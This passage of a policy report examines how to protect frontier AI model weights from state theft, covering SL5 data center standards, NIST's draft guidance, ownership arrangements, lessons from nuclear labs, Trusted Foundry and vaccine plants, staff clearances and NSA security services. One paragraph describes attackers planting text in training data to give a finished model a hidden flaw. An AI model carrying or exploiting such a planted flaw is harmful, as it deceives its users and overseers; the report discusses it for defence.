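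The government could also help with equipment. The NSA certifies network encryptors to a higher standard than the commercial products the draft requires, but only the government and its contractors can get these encryptors. Companies without government contracts also can't use the Defense Department's Trusted Foundry program, which supplies chips from vetted manufacturers. An agency could provide vetting, encryptors and trusted chips to a data center on private land, so needing any of these is not by itself a reason to move to a federal site.

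### Why training is harder to isolate

*CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in chip memory, argues that inference is more exposed than training today. Weights in training keep changing and stay on tightly controlled machines, while a deployed model sits in finished form on hardware that may belong to another company. But a developer can put a finished model behind a slow network connection and leave its software unchanged for months. Doing the same to a training cluster would stop the work.

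Training splits one calculation across thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. According to VentureBeat, the links inside a single rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips carry up to 130 terabytes per second, and Nvidia's Rubin generation doubles that. At the Blackwell rate, the links could carry a ten-terabyte model's worth of data in less than a tenth of a second. Inspecting all this traffic for signs of theft would probably slow training badly, so the SL5 standard relies on encryption between the chips and on the limit at the enclave's edge.

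Researchers also change their code constantly, sometimes testing an idea and revising it within minutes. If all code had to pass tests and be signed, each cycle would take hours or days. Thiergart and colleagues allow faster work outside the enclave, where AI models can run experiments on confined machines. Research that needs the protected weights, such as fine-tuning or studying the model's internal workings, has to stay inside. Automated proofs might speed up approvals, but nobody has yet shown that they can keep up with code that changes every day.

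RAND's inference building can run with few staff on site, but a training run needs engineers to watch it and technicians to replace parts. Guo and Tomlinson warn that one failed machine can set off a chain of faults that halts a run lasting weeks. The SL5 network can extend to an office in a city such as San Francisco, so researchers wouldn't have to move near the data center. Their office would have to meet the same construction rules as the data center, and they would leave their phones outside and work without the internet at their desks. Anthropic's prototype environments should help show how much these restrictions reduce productivity.

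Training data also poses a risk. A model learns from huge amounts of material collected outside the company, and an attacker can plant text in it that gives the finished model a hidden flaw. An inward-pointing diode would let this text through. The SL5 draft requires a separate staging area where software screens all the material and people review what it flags. The draft acknowledges that even the best detection methods available can't stop a sophisticated attacker, so a perfectly isolated cluster might still produce a sabotaged model.

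The hardest conflict may be over links between sites. Electricity is scarce, so companies increasingly train one model in several data centers at once. Microsoft, for example, connects distant sites with dedicated fiber so that they can train together almost in real time, according to Guo and Tomlinson. They warn that attackers can target these connections and intercept the traffic. The SL5 draft prohibits network connections between weight enclaves at different sites and requires anything above the outgoing limit to travel on encrypted storage devices.

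Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make training across several sites infeasible. They suggest a possible workaround for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores. Each site might work alone for a day and then send its updates by courier. A developer could also put the whole training run on one very large site, such as the one planned at Portsmouth, but the run would then depend on a single power supply and a single physical perimeter.

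### Weaknesses in current cryptography

News from December supports the ban on network links between enclaves, which looked severe in March. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and saw no immediate threat to the public. They said the weaknesses don't affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to finish switching to those standards in the first half of 2027.

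The SL5 draft does allow encrypted links between sites for the rest of the isolated network, including research offices. Each link needs two encryptors in a row, from different suppliers, so that a mistake in one product doesn't expose the traffic. But the draft doesn't require the two products to use different algorithms, and if both use the same weak one, the second adds little. A spy could also record the traffic now and decrypt it later, so the next version should probably require post-quantum encryption as well.

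Signatures may be harder to fix. The draft requires chips that accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, and the chips check those signatures with keys built in at the factory. If the signature method turned out to be weak, an attacker might forge an update that switches off the chip's other defenses, and the owner might have to replace the chips to get new keys. Nobody outside a small group knows whether the December findings apply to signatures. Data diodes enforce one-way flow without cryptography, so that part of RAND's design would keep working either way.

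### What the official standards leave out

Most data centers follow security standards written for offices, banks and ordinary cloud services. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a February 2026 report from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compares the most widely used standards with the needs of a cluster that one company owns and uses only for training. It finds the standards sound for their original purpose but not designed for AI training. Developers therefore either treat a training cluster as a normal data center or make up their own rules, which outsiders can't easily assess.

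Traditional defenses focus on traffic entering or leaving a building, but most traffic in a training cluster stays inside. Another gap is the security of the small management computers that let administrators restart and update servers remotely, since an attacker who controls these can spread through the whole cluster. The standards also have too little on protecting snapshots of the model.

NIST's draft, SP 800-239, followed on July 27. The draft, by Guo of NIST's computer security division and Tomlinson of CAISI, cites the AI Action Plan's call for new technical standards as its starting point. It divides an AI data center into zones for computing, storage, outside access and management, then compares the center with the supercomputers for which NIST already has security guidance. The table compares the main gaps the think tank identified with the two drafts.

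| Gap | NIST's draft | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy traffic inside the cluster | Recommends monitoring for unusual patterns | Encrypts links between chips and limits what leaves |
| Management computers and firmware | Describes the attacks and recommends hardware that checks software before it runs | Requires chips that verify their own firmware and shut out the server |
| Snapshots of the model | Treats them mainly as a way to recover from failures | Would keep snapshots of protected models in the enclave |
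| Emanations | Leaves the building to a separate project | Requires shielded rooms and racks |
| Few suppliers | Describes the danger and leaves the supply chain to a separate project | Requires inspections and, where possible, several suppliers |

Guo and Tomlinson cover only the computing environment. They leave the site's perimeter, the building, power and cooling controls, the supply chain and personnel to a related effort. They offer what they call basic recommendations, such as logging queries, continuously checking every user and device, and requiring a person's approval for critical actions. They mention that some high-security data centers can limit the rate of incoming and outgoing data, but they don't require a limit or specify what it should be.

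The NIST draft falls well short of the Action Plan's aim of a standard for data centers that can resist the most capable states. It defines no level of protection for a builder to meet. NIST's guidelines also don't apply to national security systems, which the plan was meant to cover, unless the officials in charge of those systems approve. For private companies, the guidelines are voluntary.

The draft was not intended as the final standard, and more parts are being developed. NIST's (2026) agenda for a workshop on July 22 and 23 lists talks on a CAISI framework for a data center security standard, a RAND standard for SL3, and the SL5 standard. The SL5 group also presented "AI705", an adaptation of the SCIF construction rules to AI data centers. An official from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which is responsible for the original rules, gave opening remarks. If NIST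 or the intelligence agencies adopted AI705, a government inspector could accredit a company's building against it, instead of the company having to assess itself.

### Building new or retrofitting

Developers are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers while these standards are still drafts. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy report that drew on 21 experts, warns that the new sites are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. It argues that security is simpler and cheaper to include from the start, and that some features can't be added later. The institute wants a standard issued in phases, starting with today's best practice, so that builders have something to follow before the final version is ready.

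Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, makes the case more dramatically, after a year of research and a visit to one large data center with former special forces members. In *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Perrigo's account of the work for TIME, Gladstone's Edouard Harris warns of dozens of "stranded assets" that nobody could bring up to the necessary level of security. Gladstone describes one attack that could cost as little as $20,000 and put a $2 billion data center out of action for six months to a year, partly because replacement parts come from China and have long waiting lists. Gladstone removed the details from the public version, so outsiders can't check the estimate. OpenAI said the report's claims about OpenAI's security seemed outdated.

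A data center that can't reach SL5 can still serve customers with models that are less tempting to steal, so calling it "stranded" overstates the problem. The word better fits a site that a developer is counting on to train its most capable model in 2029.

An operator can retrofit an existing site with staff vetting, signed code and limits on outgoing data, but continuous walls, room shielding and protected cable routes are much harder to add around thousands of running machines. Chips are in between, because owners replace them every few years anyway and could buy more secure ones next time.

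The main argument against secure new buildings is the time they take to build. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, modeled the finances of a 100-megawatt data center and found that a year's delay costs a US site about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its lifetime value. Labor and land matter far less, because computers account for most of the capital cost. If the same is true of walls and shielding, the delay they cause should concern a developer more than their price. The model uses public data and many assumptions, so its comparisons are more reliable than its exact dollar figures.

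By the same figures, doing the work before a site opens is less expensive than doing it afterward. Delaying the opening by three months costs the model data center about $178 million. Once running, it earns nearly $200 million a month, so closing it for a three-month retrofit would lose almost $600 million in revenue. The closure would save some expenses, but electricity takes less than 5 percent of revenue and the chips are already paid for. An operator could reduce the loss by upgrading one hall at a time, or by waiting until it replaced the chips.

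But new construction can't protect models developed in the next two years. A typical US project takes about 24 months from approval to running chips, so one approved today would open around the end of 2028, or in mid-2029 if security added six months. OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028. The models that most need SL5 could exist before the buildings do, and developers will have to improve their current sites whether or not they build new ones. Nevo proposed a national program to work on hardware, software, personnel and facilities at the same time, so that none would delay the others.

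The task force's six-month target suggests a way to limit how much security slows research. A developer could build the walls, shielding and cable routes into a new site from the start, run it normally, and impose the strict rules on staff and connections only when a model became dangerous enough to need them. It would pay for the construction early but keep its researchers productive. If it waited too long, however, a spy could copy the weights or plant a device before the rules took effect.

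Even a short delay is expensive for the largest projects. If the cost of delay grows in proportion to power, three months at a one-gigawatt site would cost about $1.8 billion. A developer would probably accept such a delay only under a deal like IFP's special compute zones, in which the government makes up the lost months.

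## Who would own and run a protected facility, and how earlier programs fared

Ownership affects who pays for the delays that come with a more secure building and how much control the developer gives up. A private company could build on leased federal land, the government could own a facility that a contractor runs, or a company could build on its own land after the government commits to buying some of the capacity.

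### Three ways to divide ownership

| | Private building on leased land | Government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) | Private building with a purchase commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The tenant and its investors | Congress, year after year | The company builds; the government pays for what it buys or reserves |
| Who holds the keys | The tenant, though the landlord may enter | The contractor, under the agency's rules | The company, under the contract's security terms |
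| Who may enter | Anyone the tenant admits, unless the lease sets limits | People the agency has vetted | People who meet the contract's rules, at least in the government's part |
| Who bears a breach | The tenant and its customers | The government, which may fine the contractor or cut its fee | The company, which may lose the contract |
| How fast hardware changes | As fast as customers will pay for it | As fast as budgets and approvals allow | At commercial speed, unless the contract freezes an approved design |

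These are typical arrangements, and negotiators could change any entry.

The penalties for an operator's mistakes have been small. DOE can fine a contractor for a security violation or reduce its fee, according to the Department of Energy's *Procedural Rules for the Assessment of Civil Penalties for Classified Information Security* (2005). In 2007 NNSA imposed a $3 million penalty on the University of California for violations while it ran Los Alamos, then settled for $2.8 million (NNSA (2007)). The student newspaper Daily Nexus reported that the university said it would pay from its revenue for managing the laboratory, which had come from the government. A fine of that size is about 1.4 percent of what Google reportedly spent to train Gemini Ultra.

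An AI developer might not get even that much protection. The current federal rule (eCFR) penalizes breaches of the requirements for protecting classified information, and a company's model weights are not normally classified. A developer that moved its weights into a GOCO facility would therefore need its own contract terms on who pays if someone steals the weights.

Purchase commitments can also guarantee less spending than they appear to. In *US DoD signs billion-dollar semiconductor deal*, Munoz reports that the chipmaker GlobalFoundries signed a ten-year contract in 2023 under which the Pentagon could spend up to $3.1 billion, but the company received only $17.3 million up front. A bank deciding whether to finance a secure data center would care about the minimum the government must buy, which a spending ceiling doesn't set.

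### Nevo's plan for government-owned facilities

In a 2025 proposal published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), Nevo laid out three steps leading to government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) facilities at Security Level 5 (SL5). He wanted the White House to coordinate the work over two to three years.

CAISI, the Defense Department and DOE would begin with a feasibility study. They would look for existing government and commercial buildings worth retrofitting, write detailed construction requirements, and work out what legal powers the government has and how it should run the facility.

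The Defense Department or DOE would then pay for small pilot facilities that run finished models but do no pretraining, the long first stage of training. Engineers would use the pilots to test security technology, train staff and fix design problems before work began on a full-size building. The pilots would also do sensitive work for government clients. In an emergency, they could house a model that its developer found to be critical to protect only after training it.

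If the pilots succeeded, one of the two departments would lead construction of full-scale SL5 facilities, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The Defense Department would provide physical security, and the intelligence agencies would handle counterintelligence. AI developers, chipmakers, cloud companies and specialized builders would also have to take part. The government would own the facilities, and public-private partnerships would run them, much as contractors run the DOE national laboratories. Only vetted, essential personnel could enter.

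Nevo doesn't break down the "tens of billions," specify whether it includes replacing the chips, or explain how rival developers would share the space. At IFP's figure of $45,000 per H100 chip, $20 billion would pay for a data center with about 440,000 of them. A single SL5 facility could cost about as much as the current rebuilding of the nuclear weapons complex. NNSA has 28 major construction projects under way that should together cost more than $30 billion, according to *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

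Little of this plan has visibly happened, and no agency has announced the feasibility study. RAND's August 2026 design for inference-only data centers addresses some of the same technical questions, and NIST has drafted guidance, but neither is the government survey of buildings and legal powers that Nevo asked for.

There is no public sign of a pilot either. The closest arrangement is OpenAI's model on the Venado supercomputer, but it is older than the proposal and nobody has presented it as a test of SL5. The NSPM-11 roadmap, which officials have not published, could include a study or a pilot.

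### Contractors and the nuclear laboratories

The laboratories that Nevo takes as a model have combined excellent research with serious security lapses. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2014) reports that in 1999 a presidential advisory board wrote that DOE's management of the weapons laboratories represented "science at its best" and "security at its worst". Congress responded by creating NNSA. Security incidents continued and contributed to temporary shutdowns at Los Alamos and Livermore in 2004 and 2005.

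Contractors do most of the daily work at NNSA's seven sites and provide the security. They hire, train and equip the guards, assess the risks, and maintain the cameras, alarms and fences. Federal officials write the rules and check the results. The arrangement works only if the checks are good, because a contractor has reasons to save money and to report that all is well.

After the September 11 attacks, DOE demanded much stronger defenses. NNSA's annual budget for physical security rose from about $360 million in fiscal year 2001 to $728 million in 2008. Officials then began to worry about cost and red tape. Between 2009 and 2012 they proposed $53 million in cuts, gave contractors more freedom to accept risks, inspected less often, and relied more on contractors to grade themselves.

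Activists broke into the Y-12 complex in July 2012, near the end of these reforms. DOE and NNSA later said that some of the changes at Y-12 had helped cause the break-in. GAO found that the reforms might have increased risk at the other sites too, depending on how each site applied them. NNSA then reorganized its headquarters security office twice, and started and dropped an inspection program. Some NNSA officials called the period "chaotic" or "dysfunctional".

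An AI facility could also swing between strict security and cost-cutting. Guards and inspections look wasteful in years without an incident, and researchers dislike them. The SL5 rules would slow work more than the rules at Y-12 did, so the pressure to relax them would probably be stronger.

The cost of guards shouldn't be a serious obstacle, though. The 2008 budget averages about $104 million for each of the seven sites. Phillips-Robins and colleagues model a 100-megawatt data center that earns nearly $200 million a month. Guarding it at the 2008 average would take 4 or 5 percent of its revenue, or somewhat more after inflation. A gigawatt site might spend well under 1 percent.

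Construction is a bigger worry. GAO found that by June 2025, NNSA's major projects had exceeded their approved budgets by a combined $4.8 billion, up from $2.1 billion in 2023, and their combined delays had grown from 9 years to 30. Poor project management by the contractors who run the sites was one common cause. Two uranium-processing buildings at Y-12 account for about 80 percent of the extra cost and 40 percent of the delay. The other 14 projects under construction are, on average, a little over a year late.

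The two worst projects are a poor guide to what an SL5 facility would cost, because uranium-processing buildings are unique and dangerous, while a data center is a fairly standard building that private companies put up quickly. The average delay on the other projects is more relevant, and even that could be expensive. A data center that opens a year late may contain chips that are no longer the newest, whereas a nuclear laboratory with the same delay is still useful for decades.

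DOE is now trying to build faster. Its Office of Science has let national laboratory directors, who work for the contractors, approve important stages of 20 projects, according to GAO's *Department of Energy* (2026). NNSA is preparing to limit independent reviews of projects costing between $300 million and $1 billion. It is too early to see any effect from these changes. They could save time, but GAO warned that fewer reviews could make cost estimates less reliable and delay the discovery of problems.

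Contractors' self-assessments haven't become much easier to judge since Y-12. GAO's *DOE Contracting* (2026), which examined DOE's cleanup program, found that neither the department nor its cleanup office had defined what makes a contractor's internal assurance system effective. The operator of an AI facility should face a clearer test, such as whether professional attackers can get a dummy model out of the building.

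### A secured chip supply that fell behind

The Pentagon has tried both government-owned and commercial sources of secure chips. In 1990 the National Security Agency (NSA) opened its own chip laboratory, which the company National Semiconductor ran, according to *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (Blessing, 2025). In 2004 the Pentagon and the NSA started the Trusted Foundry program, which bought chips from IBM's commercial factory. A foundry makes chips to other people's designs. The government checked the people and processes involved to keep hidden flaws out of the chips and secret designs from leaking.

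The arrangement gave the military up-to-date chips for about a decade, but the military was a tiny customer. A leading factory cost several billion dollars to build and could cost billions more each year to run, according to *Trusted Defense Microelectronics*, GAO testimony to Congress (Mak, 2015). One Department of Defense budget line for Trusted Foundry held $33.3 million in fiscal year 2013 and $34.7 million in 2014. Other offices may have paid more, but sums of this size were not enough to keep IBM in a business it wanted to leave.

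IBM was losing money on chipmaking, and in October 2014 it agreed to pay GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take the business (Burt, 2014, *IBM to Pay Globalfoundries $1.5 Billion to Take Chip Business*). The main investor in GlobalFoundries was an arm of the United Arab Emirates government, so the Pentagon's only trusted source of leading chips passed to a foreign-owned company. The program had accredited 63 other suppliers by August 2014, but none made leading-edge chips that met the Pentagon's needs. Mak told Congress that the Pentagon had no near-term alternative and that its strategy had not accounted for the risk of depending on one company.

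In 2018 GlobalFoundries gave up on chips more advanced than 12 nanometers (smaller is generally better). Nvidia's recent AI chips use processes of about 4 nanometers or less. According to the National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024), the program's sites are now far behind the leading edge. If the Pentagon had begun designing its own AI chip around 2018, its security rules would have required a 90-nanometer process. Blessing puts the limit at 12 nanometers, and the two figures may reflect different grades of accreditation. Either way, the chip would have been slower than a commercial one.

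The program was still useful because weapons stay in service for decades and need old chips that commercial chipmakers no longer want to make. GlobalFoundries' 2023 agreement was the third ten-year contract in a row for the same business, according to I-Connect007's *U.S. Government Awards GlobalFoundries New $3.1 Billion, 10-Year Contract for Secure Chip*. But the program couldn't keep a small, secure source at the front of a fast-moving market.

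The Pentagon has since tried to rely less on secure factories. It planned to buy more chips on the commercial market and check them for tampering. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General examined this change in *Evaluation of the Department of Defense’s Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022). In Aviation Today's *Mitigating Risks in the Commercial Microelectronics Supply Chain* (2023), Victoria Coleman, a former director of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, explained that Trusted Foundry protects classified designs during manufacturing, while the newer method covers a chip's whole life. In 2024 the Pentagon also awarded Intel $3 billion for Secure Enclave, a program meant to supply the advanced chips that GlobalFoundries can't make.

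### Keeping a data center's chips current

A secure data center is easier to keep up to date than a secure chip factory, because it can buy the same chips as everyone else, as Los Alamos plans to do for its next two supercomputers. The National Academies found that military and industry needs overlap in storing and processing large amounts of data, but not in radar or electronic warfare. A protected facility can therefore keep up with industry if it replaces its chips on time.

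Suppose the best chips double in performance per dollar every two years. A commercial operator that buys the newest chips and keeps them for four years starts level with the best available and ends with a quarter of their performance per dollar. If security approval adds a year before the chips go into service, a protected facility starts at 71 percent and ends at 18 percent. If Congress also skips one replacement, so the chips must last eight years, the facility ends at about 4 percent. In this example, a missed replacement leaves the facility much further behind than a slow approval does.

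Replacing the computers would also be the larger expense. If they made up two-thirds of the cost of a $20 billion facility and lasted four years, replacing them would cost about $3.3 billion a year. That is several times what NNSA spent on physical security at all its sites in 2008, even after adjusting for inflation. Congress would have to provide the money every year, including years with stopgap budgets, or the developers would take their training runs elsewhere. An inference facility for intelligence agencies could use older chips, because its users care more about secrecy than about having the fastest computer.

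Under a lease or purchase commitment, a private owner would replace the chips to keep its customers. The government could help by specifying computing performance and security tests in its contract rather than a particular machine. If the contract specified an approved design, each new generation would require a new negotiation. The building would also need spare power and cooling capacity, since new racks of AI chips have tended to draw more electricity than the ones they replace.

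Custom security hardware could repeat the Trusted Foundry problem. If a protected facility needed chips that nobody else bought, the manufacturer would have little reason to update them, just as IBM had little reason to keep its factory. Large developers have a better chance of getting protective features into the chips that Nvidia sells to everyone. Any custom parts, such as the data diodes in RAND's design, should be small and separate from the main processors so that an operator can replace the processors without redesigning the rest.

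### Vaccine plants that waited for an emergency

A facility with modern equipment can still fail because it has been used too little. After the 2009 flu pandemic, when vaccines arrived too late for many people, the US health department set up three centers for emergency manufacturing. The centers were supposed to make at least 50 million doses within four months of a flu pandemic, and to help other companies develop drugs and vaccines in the meantime.

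Under contracts signed in 2012, the government spent about $400 million on facilities and training for three centers, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023). The centers' owners added about $205 million. Between 2012 and the COVID-19 pandemic, the government ordered only about $33 million of work, and one center got no orders. A 2018 review found that two centers were using none of their available capacity and the third was using 7 percent.

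Officials told GAO that keeping a plant ready costs $30 million to $60 million a year. The program was spending about $4 million a year on orders. Officials avoided certifying the centers as ready because certification would have required them to pay fees they had no money for. Private manufacturers stayed away, partly because they feared that the government would displace them in an emergency.

When COVID-19 came, the government spent more than $750 million to reserve space at the two centers still in the program. Neither could make vaccines reliably on a national scale. Both were still setting up quality systems and training workers when they should have been producing doses.

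One of them was Emergent BioSolutions' plant in Baltimore. In April 2020, federal inspectors found poor staff training and weak barriers against contamination there. The government signed a $628 million contract with Emergent the next month anyway, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022). An Emergent executive privately told a colleague that "room to improve is a huge understatement" for the company's quality group.

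Emergent made vaccines for both Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca at the plant. Before an inspection in February 2021, employees removed tags marking batches with possible defects. An outside consultant said they did this "to avoid drawing attention". In March, Emergent found it had cross-contaminated the two vaccines, and production stopped from April to July. The government ended the contract in November.

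By May 2022 the plant's quality failures had led to the loss of nearly 400 million doses, and in August the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis put the total above 525 million. Regulators did release more than 180 million doses from the plant. The cost to taxpayers is less clear. The subcommittee's staff wrote that Emergent received $330 million before the contract ended, while GAO lists $506 million for the order that reserved Emergent's capacity. The staff worked for Democrats investigating a Trump administration contract, but they relied heavily on the companies' emails, and GAO also found serious quality problems.

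An SL5 facility left empty until a dangerous model appeared would have much the same weakness. Its engineers would not have practiced loading a frontier model, replacing failed machines or handling a suspected theft. Nevo's pilots would avoid some of this problem by doing regular work for government clients. The health department drew a similar conclusion for its replacement program, which was to rely more on large manufacturers whose ordinary business keeps their workers in practice. For AI, that favors a purchase commitment with a company that already runs large data centers.

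Idle space should be easier to fill in a data center than in a vaccine plant, since companies are short of computing power. But every outside customer brings more people and network connections into a building meant to limit both. Developers might also fear losing their space in a crisis, as the vaccine makers did, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives them a recent reason to. A contract could reduce that fear by guaranteeing notice, compensation and the right to remove their model weights.

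Theft would also be harder to detect than contamination, because tests can reveal a spoiled vaccine, but a model works the same after someone copies it. An operator might therefore be able to hide a security failure for years, so inspectors would need to arrive unannounced and read the access records themselves.

### Clearances and foreign staff

Staffing a protected facility may be harder than building it. Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project*, the Gladstone AI study that described the vulnerability of existing data centers. A senior researcher at a leading developer told them that "well over 50%" of researchers at frontier laboratories were born abroad, and that many were Chinese nationals. This is one unnamed person's estimate, and it overstates the share that a citizenship rule would exclude, because some researchers born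 abroad have become US citizens.

Normally, only US citizens can get a security clearance. Others may qualify for a Limited Access Authorization, which lets them see specific classified information up to the Secret level. This authorization would not admit them to a typical SCIF. Harris and Harris want the government to expand these authorizations, which already help national laboratories hire foreign talent.

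Suppose 300 employees need some access to a developer's training cluster, 55 percent of them were born abroad, and half of those have become citizens. A rule that admitted only citizens would exclude about 80 people. Some would be experts whom the company couldn't quickly replace, and they might leave for a rival that kept its models in an ordinary building. Losing them would weaken the developer's model, even though the model would be better protected.

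Even citizens have to wait for clearances, and national security and intelligence professionals told Harris and Harris that the Top Secret process is too slow, though the two give no processing times. If a clearance took nine months, a researcher who stayed with the company for three years would be unable to do the job fully for a quarter of that time. Such a delay matters less at a nuclear laboratory, because its projects often last for decades.

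The checks may also miss dangers. Investigators don't search all public and commercial data, and one expert said they may not learn of a criminal record in a county where the applicant no longer lives. Former intelligence officials said China pressures people, including some US citizens, through their relatives in China. Citizenship is therefore a crude test. It would exclude loyal foreign researchers, and it wouldn't have stopped American spies such as Montes and Hanssen.

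Ownership affects how strict the rules have to be, but a facility that processes classified data has to follow the government's clearance rules whoever owns it. A facility that holds only a company's models could use separate vetting open to foreign nationals, such as the trust levels in the SL5 draft. Harris and Harris suggest an executive order to set up a faster process for AI companies and let them hire and dismiss people based on the results. Nevo thought that screening might need exceptions to employment law, and pointed to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules as a precedent.

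The number of people who need to enter also matters. An inference facility needs guards, technicians and a few engineers, and a developer could probably find enough citizens for those jobs. Researchers who never touched the protected copy could keep working elsewhere. A training facility would need many of the researchers on site, so the government would have to decide how to vet foreign staff before expecting a developer to train a frontier model there.

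## Government security services at companies' own data centers

The government could help a developer in several ways without moving its models, including by vetting staff. Government specialists can visit the training cluster, the research office and the commercial data centers, so they can help protect copies of the weights that would be outside a single protected building.

In NSPM-11, the White House told the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the NSA to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the most advanced American AI. They had 120 days, until October 3, 2026, and were to work through the NSA's AI Security Center. The memorandum lists six kinds of help that partnerships "may include", so the agencies could comply by offering only one or two. It doesn't limit the help to government contractors, and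 no company has to accept it.

### What a company can't buy elsewhere

Security firms already sell threat intelligence, such as lists of internet addresses that hackers use. The NSA can add what it learns by spying on the hackers. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, reports one industry expert's complaint that the government sends companies too much technical detail they could get themselves and too few assessments that would help executives. A developer deciding how much to spend on security would most like to know which states are trying to steal its models and how hard they are trying, and intelligence agencies are the most likely to have that information.

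Mitch and colleagues sketch how the government and AI developers could share intelligence during an attack. An intelligence agency learns that hackers are sending emails to AI companies and describes them in a "tearline", a summary that leaves out secret sources. The developers search their networks and report back, even if they find nothing. The government pools the answers without naming anyone and gives more detail to the companies that were hit. Employees with clearances could see more than the tearline, but they would have to read it in a SCIF, a secure facility for classified information, and couldn't tell most of their colleagues about it.

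On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks, publicly warned that Chinese companies were distilling American frontier models on an industrial scale, according to NSA's *News & Highlights*. A public warning reaches every developer, but attackers can also learn from it what the agencies have noticed.

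Companies can also hire red teams to simulate attacks. Commercial tests typically last two or three months, judging by the providers' websites that Mitch and colleagues reviewed, but CISA once spent eight months testing a single federal agency. Some government teams can imitate Chinese and Russian methods that they know only from classified reports. They have also worked on isolated classified networks, which resemble what a developer would need at SL4 or SL5.

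When vetting people, the government can search intelligence files that are closed to employers. Mitch and colleagues suggest that it could run full clearance investigations on citizens in sensitive jobs, or give companies a pass or fail for each name they submit. A similar program for chemical plants found at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. A third option, a tailored check without a clearance, could cover foreign researchers but would need new legal authority. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which would probably do the investigations, already has a backlog. It also knows the threat well, since in 2023 it reviewed thousands of likely foreign attempts to get classified information and technology from industry, according to GAO (2026).

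The fourth service is joint research that companies "cannot undertake alone". Mitch and colleagues propose prototypes of tamper-resistant hardware for large models, and large-scale trials of chips that hide data from the rest of the computer. An agency that needs secure computing could be the first customer for such equipment and test it on real work. The results could fill gaps in official standards. The RAND team compared 126 of the measures for SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of security rules and found no detailed standard for several of the measures, including regularly trying to steal one's own weights as a test.

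The White House is vaguest about "enhancing the physical and cyber security of our Nation's data centers", and doesn't specify whether agencies would send guards, inspectors or only advice. A company can buy fences and cameras, but not an intelligence agency's knowledge of how spies plant devices, or a defense against a foreign military. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) reports that Iranian drones hit three Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain on March 1, 2026. It also notes that no legal framework defines what protection the United States owes to American-linked data centers abroad.

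The last item is technical support like that for defense contractors, which already exists and has published some results.

### Partnerships after the October deadline

No developer is publicly known to be a partner under this part of NSPM-11, but companies that work with an intelligence agency may not disclose it.

The NSA has renamed its AI center to match the administration's vocabulary. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* describes the center's mission as secure AI in national security systems and among defense contractors. This mission is narrower than the task in NSPM-11, which covers the developers' own technology. The page invites partnerships with industry but names no partner companies. Most of the center's known output is guidance, such as the advice on preparing for AI incidents that it published in October with NIST, CISA and others (NSA (2026)). Any company can follow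 that advice without a partnership.

Talks were under way before the deadline. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) quotes the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, as saying in late August that there were "a lot of conversations" with frontier model companies. He didn't name the companies, and he was talking mainly about the NSA's desire for access to their models. A developer could grant that access without getting any help with its own security.

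The agreements that have been made public cover model testing. In May 2026, CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it evaluate models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements, so every major American developer now takes part, as SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) points out. CAISI examines what the models can do, whereas NSPM-11's partnerships are meant to protect the models from theft.

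Companies may also struggle to know whom to call. Mitch and colleagues interviewed people who found the number of government contacts confusing, and recommended a single lead agency for AI developers. NSPM-11 calls for agencies to coordinate their dealings with companies only "when practicable". On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's work with AI firms and others. The force could become that single contact, but Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA had no visible part in it.

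### Free services for defense contractors

The NSA has offered free protection to defense contractors for several years. NSA's *DIB Cybersecurity Services* lists four services, and a company can choose any or all of them. The first is a filter that stops a company's computers from connecting to known hostile addresses. The second searches for weak points in the systems the company exposes to the internet. The third is a private channel for threat intelligence that the NSA doesn't publish. The fourth is software that attacks the company's internal network, reports what it could reach, and checks again after repairs.

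Any company that has an active Pentagon contract or subcontract, or access to the department's nonpublic information, qualifies for the NSA center's services. Signing up can take less than 30 minutes, and the Pentagon covers the cost. Companies don't have to report breaches to the center, though their contracts may require them to report elsewhere. A frontier developer that lost its Pentagon contracts might not qualify, so NSPM-11's broader offer to "willing" companies matters more to Anthropic than to its rivals.

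The NSA counted more than 1,000 industry partners in May 2024. The Pentagon's separate program for sharing threat information had 1,300 member companies in spring 2026, according to ExecutiveGov (2026). The defense supply chain has about 300,000 companies, so each program has directly enrolled less than half a percent of them. The NSA's partners include large service providers that protect many other firms, so its program reaches more companies than it has enrolled.

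By November 2024 the address filter had blocked 4 billion suspicious connections, according to the NSA's *Cybersecurity Services* (2024). More than 140 million of those blocks, or about 3.5 percent, came from the NSA's own information. The rest presumably relied on information that a company could get from a commercial supplier. The NSA's share may still include the most dangerous attacks, since the agency concentrates on foreign states.

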